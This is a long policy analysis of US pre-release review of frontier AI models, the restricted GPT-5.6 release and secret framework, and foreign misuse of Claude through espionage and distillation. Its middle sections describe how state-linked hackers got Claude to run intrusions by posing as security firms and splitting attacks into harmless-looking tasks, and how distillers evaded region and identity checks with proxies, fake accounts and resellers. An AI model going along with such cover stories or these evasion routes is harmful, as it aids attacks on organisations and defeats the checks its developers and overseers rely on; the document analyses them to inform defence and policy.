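On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on reviewing AI models before their release. The order expressly avoids creating a release licence, which a government could withhold until a model's safeguards were good enough. But by the end of June, OpenAI was waiting for officials to agree before it sold a new model to the public.

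### The order of 2 June

The order applies to "covered frontier models" but leaves officials to define the term. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) requires them to develop a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how capable a covered model has to be. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models qualify, after consulting several officials, including the White House's National Cyber Director. A model that was good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would presumably not qualify.

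The order gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask whether a model still in development was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. Early access is meant to let operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their systems. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that welcomed the order, describes it as standardising what companies already did in programmes such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber.

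The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners. The order sets no limit on how long a developer must then wait before selling the model to everyone else. It also sets no standard that a model must meet and gives officials no new power to block one.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because the order also preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore use export law against Anthropic without contradicting the order's text. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under it to hold the government to the 30 days.

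Trump had refused to sign an earlier version on 21 May because he feared it would weaken America's lead in AI. PBS reports that the 30-day window was shorter than some in the industry expected. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order rejects an "FDA for AI" but creates what a mandatory system would most need, a government test of when a model has become dangerous.

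### GPT-5.6

The government began limiting releases before the framework was ready. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked the company to release it first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

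OpenAI's published results partly support that description. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the most powerful version, is competitive with Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a security test, while writing about a third as much text. In tests on two web browsers, however, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

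On 24 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Axios' source said Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. In Techopedia's blunter account, Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to release it publicly without approval. Altman told his staff in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder.

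The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which might just mean that it had sent officials a list. But Altman's memo and Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) both refer to approval.

OpenAI complied with the process but objected to it. The company wrote that this way of deciding access should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, developers, defenders and foreign partners. It accepted the limits because it considered them the quickest way to a broad release. OpenAI had designed Trusted Access for Cyber for thousands of defenders, but the preview included only about 20 companies, so most people who had passed the program's identity check had to wait with everyone else.

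The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that the company then got a "green light". A White House official rejected that term, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". GPT-5.6 went on general sale on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

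Neither side appears to have published the results of the extra tests or said whether OpenAI changed anything because of them. The delay gave about 20 companies a head start of less than two weeks over other users, which is little time to find and repair flaws in a large network. The wait was a small burden on other users if the tests found a serious weakness, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

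### The August framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but decided not to publish it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended White House briefings on 4 August. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either phrase. During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several agencies take part. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their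 final form, which makes the results more relevant to what customers will get but leaves less time to fix problems.

Companies that attended agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). They could not photograph or scan the document and had to rely largely on memory. One source in Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) summarised the definition of a covered model as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". That definition may be enough for OpenAI or Anthropic, which talk to officials constantly. But a smaller developer that was not invited may not know whether its next model will need a review, or how to ask for one.

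The framework excludes open-weight models and expressly does not restrict them after their release. Officials could add them later, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Chinese developers had little reason to join in any case. A source told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces".

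In September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework, the names of its participants and the legal authority for it. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group sued because, in its view, the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could use them, without oversight from Congress or the public. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, although The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it had reached an agreement with the group in September.

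The government had to provide an index of the records it withheld, which is the best evidence of how it has used the process. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the index lists a seven-page framework dated 31 July and 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The messages run from 25 June, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview, to 17 September, so officials were still clearing partners more than two months after GPT-5.6 went on general sale. The government cited a draft executive order dated 24 May, which it also withheld, as the legal authority for the framework.

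The index does not name the models, so it is hard to link the framework to particular autumn releases. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reports that OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September and held back the model's most advanced security features. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, reports that OpenAI pulled the release of GPT-6.1 in late September after security worries. Officials may have asked for either decision, but no public evidence shows that they did. OpenAI and Anthropic also had their own safety reasons to hold models back, as Anthropic did in November. Because the framework is secret, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the government requested a limit or the company chose it.

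### Whether this is a licensing system

Critics called the arrangement a licensing system within days of the GPT-5.6 preview. Lee (2026) argued in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the preview settled whether the June export order had singled out Anthropic or begun a policy for the whole industry. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, makes the fullest version of the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It concedes that no single step created a licence, but argues that officials had set standards for models, chosen who got them early and influenced when the public could buy them. It adds that the order against Anthropic showed other developers what might happen if they refused.

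The administration can cite the text of its order and OpenAI's account. OpenAI described its limits as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation, according to Fortune (2026). No law required OpenAI to wait. Companies had also cooperated with government testers long before June. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had offered models for testing before release since 2024. A company might reasonably want the government's help finding flaws, and might value a record of cooperation if someone later misused its model.

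The disagreement is mostly about what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. On 12 June, Anthropic failed to meet a demand to take its models down and received a legally binding order about four hours later. When Lutnick called Altman less than two weeks afterwards, OpenAI had good reason to expect similar treatment. The threat may have been legally weak, but OpenAI would have had to risk its main product to test it.

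"Licensing in practice" is a fair description of the GPT-5.6 release, because the government approved individual customers and OpenAI waited for its agreement before a general release. The evidence since August is weaker because it shows only that officials kept clearing early customers, not that they decided when any later model could go on general sale.

The voluntary label also makes the arrangement harder to challenge in court, because a company that agrees to wait has no refusal to contest. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a permit system without a basis in statute, and that courts would quickly have stopped an attempt.

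### What a statutory licence would add

American drug law is an example of a real licensing system. It lists the grounds on which the Food and Drug Administration may refuse a new drug. The agency has 180 days to approve the drug or offer a hearing, unless the applicant agrees to more time. It must explain what is wrong with an application, and the company can appeal a refusal to a federal court. Under these rules, a company knows what to prepare for and can contest the result, although quick or wise decisions are not guaranteed.

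Executive Order 14409 gives developers few procedural protections. The threshold for a covered model is classified, and the government shares its assessments only "as appropriate". Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, points out that the order sets no deadline for a response and leaves developers with limited ability to challenge a decision that their model is covered. The order does not require officials to give reasons and provides no appeal.

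Some secrecy is justified. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a detailed test of hacking skills might help attackers. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish the rules. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but making public an initial screen based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether they faced a review.

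Published rules would also make favouritism easier to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or that holds back one company's model while approving a competitor's. There is no evidence that either has happened, but an excluded organisation might never find out, because the government treats the list of partners as secret.

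The James Madison Institute, by contrast, argues that any regulatory choke point will eventually become a political tool for whoever is in power, and it prefers voluntary testing without new legislation. This is a good reason not to give officials broad power to refuse releases, but a weaker argument for the present arrangement, in which officials already have a choke point and do not have to explain how they use it. A licence would also have drawbacks, such as slower releases and legal costs that large companies can bear more easily than small ones. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) adds that courts have not settled whether model weights are speech, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licence for them either way.

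Mandatory testing, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in June 2026, is a possible middle course. A law could require every developer of a powerful model to submit it for testing and publish a summary of the results. It need not amount to a licence, because the company could still decide whether to release the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a major developer can decline to take part in a voluntary system, and mandatory testing would close that gap. To stop a company from releasing a model that did badly, Congress would also have to define failure and decide who could act on it.

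Several bills cover parts of this, but none appears to have become law by early December 2026. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, but in July the Congressional Research Service still listed it as a discussion draft. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, introduced in the House, would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. The AI Incident Reporting Act would have the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders about serious incidents. The Center for American Progress describes two newer bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at the problem. It wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

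### What the reviewers test

A review could examine a model's abilities, its safeguards or its customers, and each choice leads to a different kind of protection. The order's benchmark measures abilities, but officials have also considered safeguards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined those on Fable 5 in June, and Axios' source said the government wanted to be sure that companies with models as strong as GPT-5.6 had adequate safeguards.

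Officials have also examined customers. The government said it withheld the 28 messages about trusted partners because it had derived the partners from confidential customer lists. These messages make up nearly all of the records in the index, but this does not show that officials spent most of their effort on customers, because Protect Democracy had asked for documents identifying the partners, not test results.

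A capability test can show which models need safeguards, but not whether they have them. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards, so they would get the same score if officials tested them without those safeguards. If approval depended only on that score, building a better filter would not help a developer get it. Delaying the release would give defenders time to prepare, but it would not make the model less useful to an attacker.

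Testing the safeguards is a more direct way to assess whether the public can safely use the model, and it would also reward developers for improving them. But a month is a short time for such testing. If ten testers each spent eight hours a day for 30 days attacking a model and found no universal jailbreak, the result would still be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with testers finding one every 800 hours on average. OpenAI had already spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100, an older AI chip, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Government testers are unlikely to match that effort, so they may contribute more by checking the company's methods and trying attacks that only intelligence agencies know about.

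The reviewers would also need to agree with developers in advance on what counts as failure, perhaps using a scale like the one Anthropic proposed for jailbreaks. Developers change their filters after release, so a single test before launch would gradually become outdated.

The government may know more than any company about who a customer really is. An intelligence agency, for example, might recognise that an ordinary registered business is a front for a foreign military. Officials can check customers this way for 20 companies, or for the small number of organisations in Anthropic's Specialized Access, which the government also helps to review, but not for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Once GPT-5.6 went on general sale, officials no longer had a customer list to approve, and protection depended on OpenAI's own safeguards and account checks.

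A sensible licensing system would therefore use different tests for different releases. For a model sold to everyone, the government would examine the safeguards, because almost anyone can open an account. For a version with reduced safeguards, it would examine the customers and how the developer monitors them. It would use measurements of a model's abilities only to decide whether the model needs a review.

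## Foreign users behind false accounts

Identity checks and export controls both depend on knowing who is using a model. In 2025 and 2026, two groups of foreign users hid their identities from Anthropic. Hackers that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude to break into companies and government agencies, and Chinese AI companies used it to train competing models. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so none of them should have had an account.

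### The espionage campaign

Anthropic noticed a hacking campaign in mid-September 2025 and made it public in November. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Particle.news' *Anthropic Says China-Linked Hackers Used Claude to Run Largely Autonomous Cyber-Espionage* reports four confirmed breaches, none of them at the US government.

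The group had built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The software split each intrusion into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude, which looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data they took. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

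Claude's training should have made it refuse. The operators got around this by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and to be running defensive tests. They also gave Claude only a small piece of the operation at a time, so each job looked harmless on its own.

At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several every second, and this sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. By then the group had already broken into some organisations. Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. It then improved its security classifiers and began developing a way to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

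Claude's mistakes also slowed the hackers down, because they had to check its results. It often overstated its findings, and sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. These mistakes are not a dependable safeguard, because they will become less common as models become more reliable.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Outside experts pressed Anthropic for technical indicators, according to Particle.news. Such indicators, including the addresses of the attackers' servers and the fingerprints of their files, let other defenders search their own networks and test the attribution. Anthropic's 13-page report contains none and does not explain why the company blames the Chinese state. Anthropic estimated the 80 to 90% figure from the timing and volume of requests. The company also sells Claude to defenders, and the report urges security teams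 to adopt AI, although it acknowledges that the attackers fooled the model with a simple cover story.

The evidence for the intrusions is stronger than the evidence for who was behind them. Anthropic could read the hackers' commands in its own records, but it had to infer who was giving them. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September report on newer cases, attributes the 2025 campaign to a "suspected" state-sponsored group. The 2026 report does include technical indicators for several of the newer cases.

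Anthropic has not disclosed how the group got its accounts, so it is hard to tell which other checks might have stopped it. The company already barred users in China, so the group either worked from another country or disguised its location. A rule about ownership would have achieved little, because an intelligence service would hide its stake in a company. A payment check might have linked accounts that used the same card, but a state could use a different card for each account.

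An identity check had a better chance of working, because the users' cover story was a lie about their employer. Anthropic could have asked for evidence that they worked at a security firm, as it and OpenAI now do before loosening safeguards for security professionals. The group would then have needed to take over a real firm's account or set up a convincing front. A state could do either, but it would have taken longer than making a false claim in a prompt.

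### The ban based on ownership

Shortly before it noticed the hackers, Anthropic had closed a gap in its regional rules. Its terms already excluded customers in China, but Chinese companies could still use Claude through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the exclusion to organisations controlled by companies from unsupported regions, wherever those organisations operate, including any that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by such companies. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) describes the ban as the first public move of its kind by a major American AI company and reports that it could affect hundreds of millions in revenue.

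Anthropic argued that the law in countries like China can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of what its staff want or where they work. Anthropic also feared that subsidiaries would use Claude for distillation.

The rule can stop a company that applies under its own name. If Alibaba openly held 60% of a firm in Singapore, Anthropic would turn the firm away. If Alibaba held 45% and small investors held the rest, Anthropic would have to judge whether 45% amounted to control. Either way, Anthropic would first have to know about the stake. Firms that disclose their owners bear most of the burden. A European carmaker with a Chinese parent loses access to Claude even if its engineers only want help with a parts catalogue. Anthropic's argument about legal compulsion applies to honest firms too, so turning them away may be justified, but the rule does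 little to stop firms that lie about their ownership.

### Distillation through thousands of accounts

Companies routinely distil their own strong models to make smaller and cheaper ones, which learn to imitate the best of the original's answers.

In February 2026, three American developers reported that competitors were distilling their models without permission. OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Lawfare reports that Google described a campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

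In a 10 June letter to senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures as 28.8 million exchanges and about 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic had raised its counts again and named more companies.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
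|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No new count |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

Alibaba's campaign continued after the letter to the senators. The later count includes at least 122 million exchanges that were not in the letter, even if it also includes all 28.8 million that were. If these additional exchanges all came after 5 June, Alibaba's daily rate more than tripled. Otherwise, Anthropic had missed a large part of the traffic when it wrote the letter.

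The companies spread this traffic across many accounts. The letter's figures average about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a programmer could easily reach in a morning. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. Alibaba was less careful at its peak, sending nearly 3 million exchanges a day through some 3,500 accounts, or about 860 each.

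According to Anthropic, Moonshot used Claude to answer some customers who thought they were using its Kimi model, and saved some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did the same with selected users. As a result, Anthropic received confidential documents from a Chinese technology company and working passwords for a Russian government database. The owners of this material almost certainly did not know that an American company was processing it.

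### The September advisory and China's defence

The US government took up the developers' complaint in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a White House memo accusing actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to copy American models. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*.

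On 8 September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The three American security agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They recommend that American developers share information with each other and with cloud companies, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and watch for signs such as new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage.

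Five of the six companies also appear in Anthropic's reports, which is some corroboration, though the agencies may have relied partly on Anthropic's data. The advisory contains some errors. Its list of models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. It also states that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5, but the Moonshot traffic Anthropic describes went mostly to its Opus models. These errors don't refute the main accusation, for which the developers have published much more detail, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for specifics.

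Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The regulators said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. It found that the government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers but does not tell companies to distil American models.

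The White House agrees that distillation is legitimate. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, calls it vital to open innovation and objects only to "large-scale, covert" copying of proprietary technology. The two governments therefore disagree mainly about whether these campaigns were theft. China's defence is much stronger for open research than for the use of thousands of accounts under false names. An example of open research is a 2024 paper in which a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University explained how it had used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train an Alibaba model.

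Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up with American ones. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The number of exchanges cannot settle this, because it measures how much data the companies collected, not how much that data improved their models. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it has not published the figures.

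### How distillation differs from an attack

Anthropic and the agencies both describe distillation in the language of cyberattacks, but it differs greatly from the espionage campaign, in which hackers broke into other people's computers. A distiller may ask only for help with ordinary programming or data analysis, and get a correct and harmless answer. A student might also send the prompt Anthropic gives as typical, a request that the model act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full.

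Distillation is generally legal, though it breaks the developers' terms when a customer uses it to build a competing model without permission. American export rules have not usually treated remote use of software as an export, so Anthropic's refusal to serve China was mostly its own decision. The methods can still be criminal. Anthropic describes accounts that used stolen credit cards and login details, which makes the cards' owners victims regardless of how the accounts were used.

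The broader harm is to the US lead in AI that export controls are meant to protect. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China so that Chinese companies cannot train equally strong models. The restrictions achieve less if those companies can train on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic replies that distillation makes chip controls more necessary, because doing it at scale also takes advanced chips. This is only partly convincing, because although training the new model requires chips, Anthropic's own computers generate the answers. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team can pay for one difficult answer and reuse it many times.

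Anthropic also argues that distillation spreads dangerous abilities without the safeguards. In its research, a model distilled from a stronger one could gain dangerous biological or hacking skills even when the exchanges used to train it barely covered those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. If so, a filter that blocks questions about weapons cannot prevent the transfer, and the developer has to stop the distiller from collecting answers at all. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since distillation also helps its competitors. Outsiders would need to see the experiments to judge the size of the effect.

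### Why checks at sign-up fail

A location block relies on where a connection appears to come from. The companies reached Claude through proxy services, which pass on a customer's requests from an address in another country. Most of the accounts Moonshot used appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Alibaba used home internet addresses, disposable email accounts and virtual payment cards. Location blocks did not stop these companies, but they still stop people who make no effort to hide, who are probably most would-be users in China.

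A front company can pass a document check with genuine registration papers. Anthropic reports that MiniMax set up a shell company, with no obvious links to itself, that resold access to American models, apparently to collect customers' exchanges with them. The ownership rule would exclude such a company if Anthropic knew who owned it, but a parent company can hide its ownership by having someone else hold the shares.

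Resellers cause a different problem, because the account holder is not the person asking the questions. Anthropic investigated an account that someone had used to draft a grant application for research on dangerous viruses at a state-linked laboratory. It found that the account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Checking the account holder's passport would have revealed nothing about any of them. The Chinese company SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and no check on SenseTime at sign-up could have prevented that.

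Stolen credentials also let attackers get around identity checks. In another case in Anthropic's September report, criminals stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic had a real customer on file for that key, and the customer was one of the victims.

Banned users can also come back. In May 2026, Anthropic shut down a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries, including some at military institutions, covert access to Claude. The operator regained access within days and was using subscriptions under new identities within weeks. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another set of accounts.

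Stricter identity checks would at least make new accounts more expensive. Suppose a false identity that passes the check costs $50. The accounts described in Anthropic's June letter averaged about 1,150 exchanges each, so the identities would add about 4 cents per exchange, or $1.25 million for the whole campaign. Alibaba could easily afford that. But if Anthropic caught each account after 100 exchanges, the same number of exchanges would require 288,000 identities and cost $14.4 million. Identity checks therefore work much better when the company also detects abuse quickly.

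### Finding accounts that belong together

Anthropic found the distillers mainly by comparing accounts with each other. This can work even when an operator gives every account a different name and passport, because the accounts still have to do the same job. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Details attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched its public product plans, and it redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

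Combining signals helps distinguish distillers from honest users. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and investigators check for three signals, such as a shared card, synchronised timing and a repeated prompt. Each signal appears in 90% of distillers' accounts and 1% of honest ones. An account with one signal has a 92% chance of being honest. If the signals are independent, that chance falls to 11% with two signals and about 0.1% with all three.

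Real signals are not independent. Forty employees of an honest company may share a payment card, start work at nine and send the same prompt from the same software. A developer that banned accounts just for resembling each other would ban many of its best business customers. Anthropic can reduce this risk by requiring users to verify their identity when its systems detect possible resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. In the example, a rule that required verification for every account with a particular signal would affect about 1% of users, most of them honest people who could pass by showing a passport.

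Payment checks are also more useful for linking accounts than for screening them at sign-up. A stolen or virtual card may pass when someone opens an account, but a card that appears on fifty accounts links them all. Once Anthropic attributes a group of accounts to one organisation, it can act against the whole group, which leaves the operator less time to move its traffic.

This method works best against large campaigns. The Shanghai team's 5,000 answers would hardly stand out from a single busy programmer's traffic. Distillers also mix their requests with those of unrelated customers, as one proxy network did while running more than 20,000 accounts at once. Some customers' contracts require Anthropic to keep none of their data, so investigators have less to compare. The covert research platform used such an arrangement to hide what its users were asking.

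The companies also divide their requests among several developers and cloud services. The agencies advise sharing information to counter this, and Anthropic already exchanges technical indicators with other developers and cloud companies. Lawfare doubted that the White House's April plan, which relied largely on such sharing, would worry Chinese developers much. Anthropic's largest counts come from the months after the memo, which supports that doubt.

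### After a distiller has been found

An operator learns from a ban that Anthropic has found the account. Subtly altering the answers instead, as the agencies suggest, would avoid this and might spoil the distiller's training data. But it would be a hidden safeguard like the one on Fable 5 that Anthropic apologised for in June, and it would harm honest users caught by mistake in the same way. The altered answers could also reach Moonshot's customers, who did not know they were using Claude. Distillers can partly protect themselves by testing the quality of the answers to detect such countermeasures, which the agencies report some already do.

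Anthropic can also make Claude's answers less useful for training without identifying which users are distillers. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which distillers want most. Some distillers found ways to recover the full text, and Anthropic has since added further restrictions for new accounts.

Technical safeguards also protected some abilities from users whose identity Anthropic did not know. Zhipu tried to distil Fable 5's hacking skills, but gave up because the model's security filters spoiled the results. It switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's model, whose safeguards its employees considered weaker. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which only approved organisations could use. In biology, because of the filters, a researcher working on dangerous strains of bird flu switched to older models that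 could offer little more than clerical help. But the filters let through projects on toxins that might lead to either painkillers or weapons, and Anthropic concluded that a filter alone cannot handle such work because it can't detect the user's intent.

Most people who evade the regional rules are probably not dangerous. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, and most were ordinary civilian science. Stricter checks at sign-up would mainly exclude scientists like these, while the companies and military institutes with the most to gain could pay a reseller for access.

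## Identity checks on rented computing power

A company that has collected millions of Claude's answers still needs chips to train its own model on them. Few organisations own enough advanced chips to train a large model, so many rent them by the hour from cloud companies. A cloud company can therefore check a customer's identity before the new model exists and before anyone has decided what safeguards it will have.

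### The Egan and Heim proposal

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require such checks for the biggest users, measured by the total number of calculations their rented chips perform. It suggested starting the threshold at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were among the strongest models of 2023. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, so the scheme would at first have covered only a handful of projects, all run by organisations that could afford the paperwork.

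A cloud company can use its billing records to estimate how many operations a customer's training run requires, without looking at the customer's code or data. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform almost 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. The total is about 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

Before a customer crossed the threshold, the cloud company would verify the customer's registration, directors and beneficial owners, meaning anyone who controls the firm or owns at least a quarter of it. It would also ask what the computing power was for, keep records, and watch for use that did not match the stated purpose. It would report customers to the Commerce Department only if they fitted a high-risk profile defined by the government. Egan and Heim's examples include a firm on the Entity List, a firm with unexplained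 funding, and a firm that asks for far more computing power than the leading models need.

The customer's stated purpose is the hardest part to verify. Training a model and running one for millions of users both keep thousands of chips busy, and some cloud companies sell "confidential" computing that hides a customer's data even from the company itself. Egan and Heim suggest looking at how the customer wants the chips connected, which tends to differ between the two uses.

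A customer could also split a project among several cloud companies to avoid notice, as some bank customers split their deposits. In a later comment to the Commerce Department, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) recommend private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that would let two cloud companies find the large customers they have in common. The companies wouldn't have to reveal the rest of their lists, which is important because antitrust law limits what competitors may share. Heim and Egan also want officials to collect totals for each region every six months, so that a surge of smaller rentals from one country would be noticeable.

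Banking also shows that compliance depends on enforcement. Egan and Heim recount that American banks mostly neglected their reporting duties until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. By 2022, American financial institutions were spending an estimated $40.7 billion a year on preventing financial crime. A scheme covering a handful of cloud customers would cost far less, but the cost would grow each time the government lowered the threshold.

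### Why renting gives finer control than selling

An exporter can choose the first buyer of a chip but has little control over who gets it next or what they do with it. Buyers can also combine many small shipments into one large cluster. A cloud company, by contrast, knows how much computing power each customer uses and can cut them off the same day.

Heim and Egan opposed banning all Chinese customers from American cloud services. They proposed denying large amounts of computing power only to organisations on the Entity List. Other Chinese customers could keep renting, so officials could monitor their use and restrict it later. They argued that a complete ban would push Chinese companies to develop their own chips or rent from countries with looser rules, and that the United States would lose both the revenue and the information gained from monitoring.

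This argument understates a limit on cutting customers off. A customer who finishes training a model can download the weights and leave, and closing the account afterwards does not get the model back. The cloud company has to act before or during the training run, which lasts 90 days in the example above. Renting gives the company more control over a customer who needs the chips permanently to run a model.

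### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule for American cloud companies, based on two presidential orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers who rent American servers for their attacks. The second, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, required the department to make cloud companies report foreigners who used their services to train large models that could help with malicious hacking. Heim and Egan explain that the reporting requirement initially covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

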